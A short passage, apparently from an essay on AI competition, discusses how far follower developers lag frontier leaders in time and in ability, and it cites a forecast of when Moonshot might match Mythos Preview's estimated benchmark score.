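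The evidence suggests that followers lag the leaders by several months, and that the gap in ability widens while AI keeps speeding up the leaders' research. The lag matters more to a developer trying to recoup a model's cost, because it limits how long the model has no equivalent competitor. The gap matters more in cybersecurity or AI research, where a large difference in ability can be decisive even if it lasts only a few months. Secrecy can increase both, but only for abilities that every frontier developer is willing to keep off the market.

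scaling01's forecast offers an early test. On its own trend, Moonshot should match Mythos Preview's estimated score around 23 December 2026, with a 90% interval from early November to late February. An earlier match would suggest that followers are accelerating too, whether through distillation or their own research. A much later one would suggest that the frontier's acceleration is not reaching them. Either result would concern a model that Anthropic's staff had been using since February.
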